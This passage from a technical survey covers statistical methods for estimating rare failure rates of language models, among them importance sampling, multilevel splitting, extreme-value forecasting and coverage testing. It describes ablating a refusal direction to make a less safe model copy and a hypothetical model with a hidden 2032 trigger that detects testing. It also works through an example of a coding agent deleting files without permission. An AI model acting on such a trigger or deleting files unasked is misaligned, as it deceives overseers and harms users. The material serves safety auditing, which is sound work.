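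Liu and colleagues returned to stratified sampling. They generated ten answers to each question with their surrogate, grouped the questions by how much those answers differed in meaning, and approximated Neyman allocation from how often the answers agreed. This method needed 22.9% fewer labels on average than random sampling, but *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) points out that the figure does not count the surrogate's own answers.

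These savings are small compared with the 500-fold saving in the running example, because ordinary test questions produce plenty of errors, so a random sample already works fairly well. Rounding aside, Liu and colleagues' formula never samples one stratum at more than 1.7 times the rate of another, while the auditor in the example sampled the suspected kind at about 1,000 times the rate of the rest. Such a strong preference saves far more if the guess is right, but it also puts far larger weights on any failures the guess missed.

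### Learning a proposal from failures

The *cross-entropy method* uses failures already found to decide where to sample next. Kim and colleagues applied it to school maths problems that models almost always solve. They wrote templates with slots for names, objects and numbers, and made about 100,000 versions of each problem. A model answered each version several times, and they took its most common answer as final.

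1. Fill each slot with a value chosen uniformly at random.
2. Generate a batch of problems and grade the model's answers.
3. Keep the failures and give each one its importance weight.
4. For each slot, shift the probability of every value part of the way towards its weighted share of the failures.
5. Repeat for ten rounds, then mix in some of the original distribution as a defence against large weights.
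6. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling from the result.

The method suits these problems because the failures cluster. On one template, 82% of failures by gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. When asked for 2/7 of 84, the model set up the multiplication correctly but gave 12 instead of 24.

The largest reduction was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, where random sampling needed 156 times as many problems as the method. The model answered each problem 16 times. With four answers per problem, the reduction on the same template almost disappeared. Taking the most common of many answers removes scattered errors and leaves those that certain inputs cause consistently, which are the ones the method can learn to find. Most reductions across templates and models were more than twofold, but a few were close to zero. These are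 all best cases, because Kim and colleagues report the most efficient of many settings, and an auditor would have to choose the settings beforehand.

This precision was enough to separate models that all scored above 99.9%. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.0328% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%.

These rates are still 25 to 60 times the rate in the running example, and the method cannot start learning until the sample contains a failure. In the example, a first batch of 20,000 conversations would usually contain none. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) notes that importance sampling needs many failures to learn from. Owen describes a remedy for tests with a numerical score, such as how close a car came to a collision, but it does not work for pass-or-fail tests because they do not identify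 near misses. The auditor first counts near misses as failures, then tightens the threshold as the proposal improves.

The method can also concentrate samples on one cause of failure and miss another. In one of Owen's demonstrations, a failure occurs when either of two independent random quantities exceeds a high threshold. The proposal shifts towards high values of one quantity and nearly stops sampling high values of the other, so the estimate is about half the true probability. An auditor who knows of several causes can give each its own part of the proposal, but this covers only the known causes.

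Combining the rounds can make the problem worse if rounds with smaller estimated errors get more weight, because a round that happened to miss some failures will tend to have both a low estimate and a small estimated error. Owen recommends weighting round k in proportion to √k, which favours later rounds regardless of their results.

Arief and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the failure rate to avoid an undetected underestimate. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability that an input falls in that region. Their guarantee requires that a failing input still fails when any of its measurements increases. That may be true of some physical systems, but conversations have no such natural order.

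### Sampling from a less safe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues keep the input fixed and apply importance sampling to the answers. They began by asking five open models for help with 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Each model generated one answer per request by always using the most probable next token, then 10,000 answers by random sampling.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 attempts |
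|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, since a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 answers would by itself affect 63% of requests. The much lower figures for Phi-4 and Olmo suggest that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for those models. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but it had given harmful answers to more requests after about 1,000 attempts.

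To avoid sampling 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues made a less safe copy of each model. They compared the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction in that activity associated with refusing, then partly removed it so that the copy would refuse less often. They sampled answers from the copy and weighted each harmful answer y by m(y)/s(y), where m(y) is its probability under the original model and s(y) is its probability under the copy.

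A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers, but many of them are answers the original model would almost never write, so the weights become very uneven. Angell and colleagues kept the altered copy close to the original by mixing the two models' token probabilities, or by having the copy write only the start of an answer and the original finish it. They chose the settings by using the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests.

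For most requests, 1,000 answers from the copy gave about the same estimate as 10,000 from the original. Across all tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and the gains were largest where those faults were rarest.

However, the comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 direct answers was harmful, so the method's accuracy is untested where failures are rarest. One of its estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by direct sampling. If the original model can give a kind of harmful answer that the altered copy hardly ever gives, the estimate will usually be too low, as it was for the auditor who suspected only one kind of conversation.

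The probabilities also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the tested models. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Picking the worst of 25 estimates exaggerates the effect, but direct sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewordings produced harmful answers in far fewer attempts. A precise f(x) for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the same request in other words. (The next section covers forecasts from such estimates to unseen requests, and importance sampling over the inputs of small models.)

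To turn these estimates into a failure rate, an auditor would have to apply the method to requests drawn from real use, which Angell and colleagues leave to future work. In the running example, the method could help if every conversation of the failure-prone kind fails once in 100 answers. A random sample of 20,000 contains about 20 such conversations. If an altered copy of the model failed in half of them, the auditor would see about ten failures with an average weight of 0.02. At best, the estimate would be 1 in 100,000, with a standard error of about a third of that, and the auditor would not have needed to suspect any particular kind of conversation. But if one in 100 of those conversations fails every time and the others never do, the sample has only an 18% chance of containing one that fails, and altering the model does not raise that chance.

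## Can a failure rate be estimated when no failure has been seen?

Importance sampling needs at least a few failures in the sample. If every answer passes, the grades give only an upper bound on the failure rate. To estimate a rate below that bound, the auditor needs a measurement that varies among the passes, such as how close each answer came to failing. The auditor must also assume that near misses and failures have the same cause.

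Engineers make the same assumption when they use records of ordinary high tides to decide how high to build a sea wall. The method works if the worst flood is a larger version of past floods, but not if an earthquake causes it.

### Measuring how close an input comes to a failure

Before a language model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Wu and Hilton used these scores to estimate rates too low to measure by random sampling. They fed three small models, with one, two and four layers, strings of 21 to 34 random tokens, such as hexadecimal characters, pieces of Python code or English words. As a stand-in for a failure, they used one particular token getting the highest score.

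Each model was run on 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true rates, and events with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 were kept. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so a random sample of that size would usually miss the event.

Two of their four methods search for inputs that cause the event and then apply importance weights. The position-by-position search makes each token more likely if it tends to raise the target's score:

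new probability ∝ old probability × exp(s/T),

where s is the token's average effect on the target's score and T sets how strongly the search favours helpful tokens. This search treats every position separately, so it can miss an event that happens only when, say, the last two tokens match. The random-walk search can find such combinations. It starts from a random input and replaces one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score for the whole input.

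The other two methods do not need an input that causes the event. The simpler one records the *margin*, which is the target's score minus the highest score of any other token, and fits a bell curve to the margins. The event occurs when the margin is above zero. If the margins average −10 with a standard deviation of 2, zero is five standard deviations above the average, and the curve gives a rate of about 3 in 10 million.

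Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the model's internal activity for each input, just before the model scores the tokens, and splits it into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 inputs into 4.3 billion artificial combinations.

For example, suppose the event needs an unusual first part and an unusual second part, and each occurs in one input in 10,000. The sample contains six or seven of each, but probably no input with both. Among the artificial combinations, about 43 have both, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the two parts are independent. But if one input in 100,000 has some feature that produces both parts together, the true rate is about 1,000 times the estimate, and a sample of this size would miss every such input about half the time.

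Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by

loss = r − ln r − 1, where r = true rate / estimated rate.

An exact estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table shows the average losses.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
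| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Position-by-position search | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Random-walk search | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The searches gave the best estimates, and the random walk did best on the four-layer model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. Even the best average scores are about what a method would get if every estimate were ten times too high. QLD improved with more samples but levelled off while still worse than the searches, which suggests that the two parts were not really independent.

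The searches' lead also depends on the scoring. When a search finds no input that causes the event, it estimates a rate of zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real auditor would not know. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* compares the methods without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite at zero, and also corrects an error in the QLD code. In that comparison, QLD's loss on hexadecimal strings was less than half that of either search for all three models.

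*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the study, adds that more advanced searches might have done better than the two Wu and Hilton tried, and that a real developer could simply filter out a single unwanted token. The failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or a series of actions, which none of these experiments covered.

### Failures that a search cannot find

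Wu and Hilton still want methods that work without a failing input, because some failing inputs may be practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled string of fixed length. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen hash, but hashes behave like random strings, so it is easy to calculate how likely each one is.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032, and then behaves completely differently. An auditor could write newspaper articles dated 2032, but the model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it is being tested. If the auditor could find the branch inside the model that checks the year, the developer might be able to remove it without ever triggering it.

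Hilton suggests randomising the details that the auditor cannot guess, such as the president's name, so that at least a few of the articles might make the model misbehave. Suppose the model has three neurons that each check a different detail, and it misbehaves only if all three are active. If each is independently active for one article in 1,000, all three will be active for one in a billion. The auditor can calculate this rate without finding an article that makes the model misbehave. The estimate would be far too low if a single detail tended to activate all three neurons.

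Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated failure rate. If they estimate the rate by searching for failing inputs, this amounts to adversarial training, in which they train the model on the inputs they find. A method that estimates the rate from the model's internal activity might let them train against a failure that nobody knows how to cause.

So far this is mostly a hope. Hilton says his group has since turned to theoretical work on simple networks with random weights, which have no learned structure to find. He expects trained models to be much harder, and says somebody may have to point out a hidden trigger before any method can estimate how often it will act.

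### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Suppose a coding agent sometimes deletes a user's files without permission. In 1 run out of 50, it decides that some files are in the way. In 1 out of 40 of those runs, it writes a command to delete them, and in 1 out of 50 of those, it runs the command without asking. The failure rate is then

1/50 × 1/40 × 1/50 = 1/100,000.

*Multilevel splitting* estimates the three factors separately. The auditor starts 2,000 runs, and about 40 reach the first step. The auditor saves those 40 at that point, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and lets each copy continue at random. About 50 of the copies write a delete command. The auditor saves those 50 and copies them up to 2,000 in the same way, and about 40 of the new copies run the command. Multiplying the three proportions gives 1 in 100,000.

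At best, the standard error is about 26% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 1.5 million runs to match that, compared with 6,000 partial runs here. In practice the error is larger, because copies of the same run tend to have similar outcomes.

In general, the auditor gives each run a score S for how close it comes to failure and sets rising levels L₁, L₂, ..., L_K, where a run that reaches L_K is a failure. With L₀ low enough for every run to reach it,

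Pr(failure) = Π Pr(S ≥ L_k | S ≥ L_{k−1}), multiplied over k = 1 to K.

The estimate is useful only if failures pass through the intermediate levels. Suppose another 2 runs in 100,000 destroy files by overwriting them, without any delete command, which brings the true rate to 3 in 100,000. The first 2,000 runs have a 4% chance of including one of these failures, and copying runs that are about to delete something does not improve that chance. The auditor will usually still report 1 in 100,000.

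### Splitting inside the network

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* introduces GA-AMLS, which applies splitting to a model's internal activity. Its experiments use Wu and Hilton's small models and single-token events.

1. Record the internal activity just before the model scores the tokens, for 65,536 random inputs, and fit a curve with heavy tails to it.
2. Take 2,000 of the recorded points and calculate the target token's margin at each one.
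3. Keep the 40% with the highest margins and copy them until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy in small random steps guided by the fitted curve, rejecting any step that takes its margin below the cut-off.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the cut-off reaches zero, then multiply the proportions that survived.

Each full round multiplies the estimate by 0.4, so a rate of 1 in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The method never needs an input that causes the event. But it relies on the fitted curve in regions where the researchers recorded no activity, and some of the points it reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Some of its estimates for hexadecimal strings were far too low because the curve did not fit the tails well. A trigger like Hilton's year 2032 could produce activity unlike anything in the recorded sample, and the fitted curve would then be of little use for estimating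 how often that happens.

The best method depends on which errors matter more. When overestimates and underestimates by the same factor counted equally, GA-AMLS did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

Under Wu and Hilton's loss, a method can score better than another even though its estimates are further off. If a method's estimates are ten times too high half the time and ten times too low the other half, its average loss is 4.1. If another method's estimates are always twenty times too high, its loss is 2.0. An auditor deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may prefer the second method, while an auditor dividing limited staff among many possible failures may prefer the first.

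An auditor could also make GA-AMLS more cautious by multiplying its estimates by a safety factor. That factor would probably have to be large, because the method's errors vary more across tokens than QLD's do. The "true" rates are also uncertain for the rarest events, since a 1-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

### Splitting half-written answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting to one prompt at a time, while the model is writing its answers. They pause a batch of answers at regular points and group them by some sign of how they are likely to end. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, however few answers it contained.

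Suppose there are 1,000 half-written answers with equal weights, and ten of them look as if they may fail. The method makes 500 copies in total of those ten, which share their combined weight of 1%, and keeps 500 of the other 990, which share the remaining 99%. If five of the copies end in failure, they add 5 × 0.01/500, or 1 in 10,000, to the estimated failure rate.

The original model writes all the text, so the estimate is right on average whatever sign the auditor uses for grouping, but a poor sign makes individual estimates unreliable. In the example, a single failure among the answers that looked normal would add about 1 in 500 to the estimate, twenty times as much as the five other failures together. If some failures give no early warning, most audits will miss them and a few will greatly overestimate their rate.

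Liu and colleagues tested the method on a small story-writing model that occasionally writes something toxic. For one opening, about a million ordinary samples gave a rate of 1.24 in 100,000, based on 13 toxic stories. The method used 14,336 samples per run and worked best when it grouped stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later. Over 40 runs, three versions of this approach gave average estimates between 1.19 and 1.29 in 100,000.

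A single run was much less accurate. Even the steadiest version had a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the rate itself. Plain sampling would need about 2.2 times as many stories to be as precise. When the researchers grouped by the toxicity score throughout, the method did worse than plain sampling and needed about 2.6 times as many stories. Random grouping needed more than five times as many.

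They also tried harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 answers per run. For a request about illegal goods, the average estimate was 0.31%, compared with 0.25% from 10,000 direct samples. The directly sampled rate is still 250 times the rate in the running example.

The method has a clear advantage if the auditor later widens the definition of a failure. Liu and colleagues did this by lowering the toxicity threshold and regrading the stories they already had. At the lowest threshold, their best groupings gave estimates within about 2% of the reference rate. Two methods that had steered the model towards the original, narrower kind of failure gave estimates about 60% too low.

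### Forecasting the worst inputs from the ten worst so far

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability f(x) that the model fails on a given input x, which it calls the elicitation probability. A sample of 1,000 queries may contain none that usually makes the model fail, but some will have a higher f(x) than others. The paper uses the highest values in the sample to forecast the highest f(x) among many more queries.

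They first convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln f(x)).

They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high:

ln Pr(score ≥ ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

To forecast the highest score among n queries, they set the left side to ln(1/n) and solve for ψ.

For example, suppose that the top 1 in 100 queries have an f(x) of at least 10^−6, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 10^−4. On the fitted line, the exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, from 6 to 4, then to 2.67 and 1.78. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore have an f(x) of about 10^−1.78, or 1 in 60.

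The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One type, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is straight on this scale. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect that type here but do not prove it.

They tested the method on requests about 19 chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 queries on each. To avoid sampling huge numbers of answers, they mostly calculated the probability that the model would give one particular harmful sentence. They used as few as 100 queries to forecast the highest such probability among up to 90,000 queries.

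Across all these tests, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed badly. Among forecasts for 90,000 queries made from 900, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

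A smaller test sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, although many of the probabilities were not very low. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a developer's instruction would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. They used only samples in which no instruction had made the model favour that choice. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the bell curve.

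An auditor can use the same scores to estimate the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − Π(1 − f(x_i)), multiplied over i = 1 to n.

This chance can be high even if no single query is very risky.

All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, and they depend heavily on the ten queries that score highest. If those ten are all polite requests for forbidden information, and f(x) rises gradually as the wording gets more persuasive, the line may predict the effect of even more persuasive wording quite well. But if one query in 50,000 is in a language that the safety training hardly covered, it could have an f(x) of 90%, and no one could predict that from the ten scores. The method also has nothing to extrapolate from if f(x) is always 0 or 1, as in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

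### Making the failure common, then working backwards

Safety training makes failures rarer, but developers usually still have the earlier, less safe version of the model. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* uses the difference between the two versions. If M is the earlier model and N is the trained one, ALE defines a family of mixed models by

ln p_α(token) = ln p_M(token) + α [ln p_M(token) − ln p_N(token)] + constant,

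where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting α = −1 gives the trained model and α = 0 the earlier one. Larger values exaggerate the difference, which should make the failure more common than it was even before the training.

Suppose the mixed model fails in 10% of answers at α = 4 and in 1% at α = 3. If the failure rate keeps falling tenfold each time α drops by 1, it will be 1 in 100,000 for the earlier model and 1 in a million for the trained model.

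ALE builds on logit-path extrapolation, which grades answers at several settings and fits a line to the logarithms of the failure rates. In a test of telling which harmful requests a small model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, logit-path extrapolation matched plain sampling with up to 30 times fewer answers.

ALE grades answers at only one setting. It gets the slope of the line from the failures themselves, because the failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers:

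slope of ln(failure rate) = average, over failing answers y, of the slope of ln p_α(y).

For instance, suppose only two answers count as failures, with probabilities of 6% and 4%, and the logarithms of those probabilities rise by 2 and 2.75 per unit of α. The first answer makes up 60% of the failures, so the average slope is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2.75 = 2.3, which means the failure rate grows tenfold per unit.

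The line inevitably flattens when nearly every answer fails, so the auditor also has to choose a setting where failures are common but the flattening has not begun. ALE chooses this setting without grading any answers, by measuring how far the mixed model's token probabilities move from the earlier model's as α increases.

In the main example, researchers had trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write code that compares secret passwords safely. The model fails when it writes an ordinary comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. At the chosen setting of α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 answers failed, which was enough to estimate the failure rate and the slope.

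In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The researchers could check only rates high enough for direct sampling to find at least five failures, so the method's accuracy at lower rates is unknown.

### When the altered model fails in a different way

This method can miss failures that the earlier version never made. Suppose the refund chatbot from the first section misplaces a decimal point in one answer in a million and uses an old exchange rate in one in 100,000. The earlier version misplaced decimal points often but never used an old rate. As the auditor mixes in more of the earlier version, decimal errors become common, and extending the line back to the current version gives an estimate of about one in a million, but the true failure rate is eleven times as high.

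ALE tested for this problem with longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways. It checked what share of the trained or partly trained model's own failures also appeared among the mixed model's failures. The table shows four of the twelve cases. The last two columns show each estimate divided by the directly measured rate, so 1 would be a perfect match.

| Share of failures reproduced | Measured rate per 100,000 | ALE's line | Importance sampling from the same answers |
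|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 12% | 8 | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 90% | 390 | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 2,900 | 1.16 | 1.02 |

In the first row, importance sampling gave an estimate nearly 80 times too low because the sample contained none of the relevant failures. The line still came close to the true rate because the overall failure rate happened to keep falling steadily while the type of failure changed. In the second row, the failure rate did not keep falling steadily, and the line's estimate was about eight times too low. In the third row, the line overestimated the rate fivefold, although the mixed model reproduced most of the failures.

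An auditor could not make this table before a release, because calculating the first column requires a collection of the real model's failures. ALE reports both estimates because a large gap between them is a useful warning. Agreement between them is less reassuring, since both were far too low in the second row.

The method also needs the token probabilities of both models. The tests covered only one model and fixed coding prompts, so they do not show how well the method would work on a varied sample of real conversations.

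### The running example without a failure

In the running example, the auditor's 20,000 passing answers include about 20 from the failure-prone kind of conversation. If each conversation of that kind fails once in 100 answers, the auditor may be able to estimate the failure rate without seeing a failure. The token probabilities of failing answers give a lower bound on each conversation's failure probability, and the average over the sample could come close to the true rate of 1 in 100,000. Amplification could also help by making those 20 conversations fail more often, as long as the altered model fails in the same way as the original.

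If instead one in 100 of those conversations fails every time and the others never do, the sample probably contains none that fails. Every conversation in it would then have a failure probability of zero, so Jones and colleagues' method would have nothing to extrapolate from. Altering the model might make some of them fail, but those failures could have a different cause.

A method based on internal activity might still work if the failure depends on two conditions that each hold in a tenth of these conversations. About two of the 20 would meet each condition, and if the conditions are independent, both would hold in one conversation in 100. But to make that calculation, the auditor would have to pick out this kind of conversation and these two conditions from everything else that varies among 20,000 passing answers.

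## Does spreading tests across the input space find rare failures?

An auditor who does not know which kind of conversation is risky can try to test some of every kind. Software engineers often work this way, measuring *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that at least one test has run. Low coverage is a clear warning because an untested line could contain any mistake.

High coverage is less informative, because a line can work on one input and fail on the next, and a test can run a line without checking its result. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (2026), median line and branch coverage was 100% for every combination of language model and prompt used to write the tests, but some combinations produced tests that found more faults than others.

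### When does dividing the inputs help?

*Partition testing* applies the idea of coverage to inputs by dividing them into groups that the program should treat alike and testing at least one input from each. If the inputs in each group either all pass or all fail, one test per group exposes every fault.

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, found little difference between spreading tests across the input space and picking inputs at random. They simulated programs with inputs divided into 25 or 50 groups and ran one test in each group. Inputs in a few groups almost always failed, and those in the rest failed less than 5% of the time. In one case, 32 random tests were as likely to find a failure as 25 tests spread over the groups. Random tests may also take less work, since nobody has to design the groups. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* raises the same concern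 about any analysis that makes tests more effective but slower to produce.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied these simulations to find out what makes grouping work. If group h has failure rate p_h and receives n_h tests, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − Π(1 − p_h)^(n_h), multiplied over all groups.

The chance that n random tests find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the overall failure rate. The table applies both formulas to the running example, in which the auditor can grade 20,000 responses and the model fails once in 100,000 conversations. Each group gets the same number of tests.

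| How the auditor divides the traffic | Where the failures occur | Chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| No groups, random selection | In a kind that makes up 1/1,000 of traffic | 18% |
| 1,000 equal groups | In one group | 18% |
| 100 equal groups | In a tenth of one group | 18% |
| 100 unequal groups | In a group with 1/1,000 of traffic | 87% |
| 100 unequal groups | Throughout a group with 90% of traffic | 0.2% |

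With 1,000 equal groups, the failure-prone kind of input gets 20 tests, about as many as in a random sample, so grouping gains nothing even if one group matches the fault perfectly. With 100 unequal groups, it gets 200 tests, each with a 1% chance of failure, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87%. But if the failures occur in ordinary conversations instead, the auditor has spent nearly the whole budget on other inputs, as the last row shows.

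An auditor can avoid that loss by testing each group in proportion to its share of the traffic. Grouping then never does worse than random selection, but it seldom does much better when failures are rare. (With n tests, the chance that every test passes is the weighted geometric mean of the groups' pass rates, raised to the power n. Random selection uses the weighted arithmetic mean instead, which is never smaller.)

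Hamlet and Taylor concluded that grouping helps only by putting more tests where failures can occur. Whether the inputs in a group all behaved alike mattered much less. In their special-purpose simulations, mixing passes and failures within the groups made partition testing at most 22% less effective. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) rejects some of the earlier conclusions that partition testing is inefficient and argues that it is useful. The table is compatible with both views, since the result depends on whether a small group contains the inputs that trigger the fault.

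Hamlet and Taylor therefore proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to code that an inexperienced programmer wrote, that changed late in the design, or that makes a developer uneasy. An auditor of a language model could similarly favour newly added tools or subjects on which earlier models failed. (Neyman allocation, described earlier, is a formal way to divide tests using estimated failure rates.)

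Tests spread over small groups also give little information about the overall failure rate. If all 20,000 tests in the 100 unequal groups pass, the group with 90% of the traffic could still fail 1.5% of the time, because it received only 200 tests. The upper bound for all traffic is about 1.4%, ninety times the bound from 20,000 random tests.

### Covering combinations of factors

An auditor with no suspicions can describe inputs by several factors and try to cover their combinations. Suppose a conversation may be in English or another language, with or without an attached file, and with web search on or off. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of settings:

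| Language | File attached | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| English | No | Off |
| English | Yes | On |
| Other | No | On |
| Other | Yes | Off |

Testers call such a list a *covering array*. The saving grows quickly as factors are added, because each one multiplies the number of combinations. According to *TestifAI* (2026), the method assumes that most failures involve interactions between only a few factors. The four tests above would miss a failure that occurs only when a prompt combines another language, a file and web search.

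Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, measured how much such lists miss. They gave four models 1,500 questions about images. They distorted the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as adding typing errors. Each distortion had four strengths, which makes 400 combinations of image and question distortions per question. Wan and Wang ran them all, so they could check afterwards what any shorter list would have found.

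They then took the questions that a model answered correctly both without distortion and with each distortion alone. The two Qwen models got more than a quarter of these questions wrong under at least one combination of distortions, although only about 0.5% of the individual answers were wrong. The table shows the share of these vulnerable questions that an auditor would find by testing 25 combinations per question.

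| How the auditor chooses 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | LLaVA | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% | 40% | 46% |
| Covering array | 53% | 57% | 55% | 51% |
| Strongest distortions first | 65% | 68% | 68% | 61% |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80% | 80% | 79% | 66% |

Covering every pair beat random choice, but testing the strongest distortions first, on the guess that they cause more failures, did better still. Wan and Wang tried 64 covering arrays, and even the best found fewer vulnerable questions than strongest-first. Using other models' past failures to choose tests worked best, though for BLIP-2 the improvement over strongest-first could be due to chance. Building the record of those failures from scratch would take more than 300,000 model calls, so the method mainly suits developers who already have such records.

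Starting with the strongest distortions still missed some failures. The Qwen models answered some questions correctly under all 25 of the strongest combinations, but got 11% to 14% of those questions wrong under a weaker one. Each distortion was generated separately at each strength, so a weaker version could garble a different word.

These models always chose the most probable next token, and about 90% of the Qwen models' failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated the tests. So one test per combination was usually enough. In the running example, an array might well include the failure-prone kind of conversation, but a single test of it would pass 99 times in 100.

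### Covering the inside of the network

Code coverage is of little use for a neural network, which runs much the same code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced *neuron coverage* as a replacement. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units and produces a number for each input. It counts as covered if that number exceeds a chosen threshold t on at least one test:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed t on some test) / (all neurons).

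Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In a six-neuron example from *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020), the same input covers 67% of the network at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75. With a low threshold, coverage can reach its maximum too soon. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly every neuron, and adds that unusual behaviour can remain after coverage reaches 100%.

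DeepGauge, a set of finer measures from 2018, divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into sections. It then counts how many sections the tests reach and checks whether any test pushes a neuron outside that range, as described in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

Early studies found that adding adversarial examples, inputs with small changes designed to cause mistakes, tended to raise these scores. This suggested that coverage might help find faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the search for mistakes probably found the faults and that high coverage had little to do with it, because adversarial examples occur almost everywhere in the finely divided space that the measures define.

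Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing two standard methods of generating adversarial examples to also reward more varied neuron activity. They then generated 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks that recognised objects or digits or steered a car. Of 64 comparisons, only two showed a strong positive link between neuron coverage and the share of attacks that succeeded, while 33 showed a negative one. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural and to push the networks' answers towards a few categories. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against treating neuron coverage as a goal when generating tests, though they do not call it useless.

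In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to repair the measure by removing the threshold and recording how the neurons in each layer vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) showed in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, their variance is 100. Adding tests with values of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, although the tester has checked more. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. Shuffling the same images changed the score by up to 10%.

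Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also defend coverage against part of the criticism. They argue that a test set of only extreme cases might find many faults while covering little, and that a good test set also needs ordinary and borderline cases. They point out that researchers have judged these measures almost entirely on adversarial examples. A weak link between coverage and adversarial examples does not show how well coverage would find mistakes on unaltered inputs, which are the mistakes an auditor of everyday traffic would look for.

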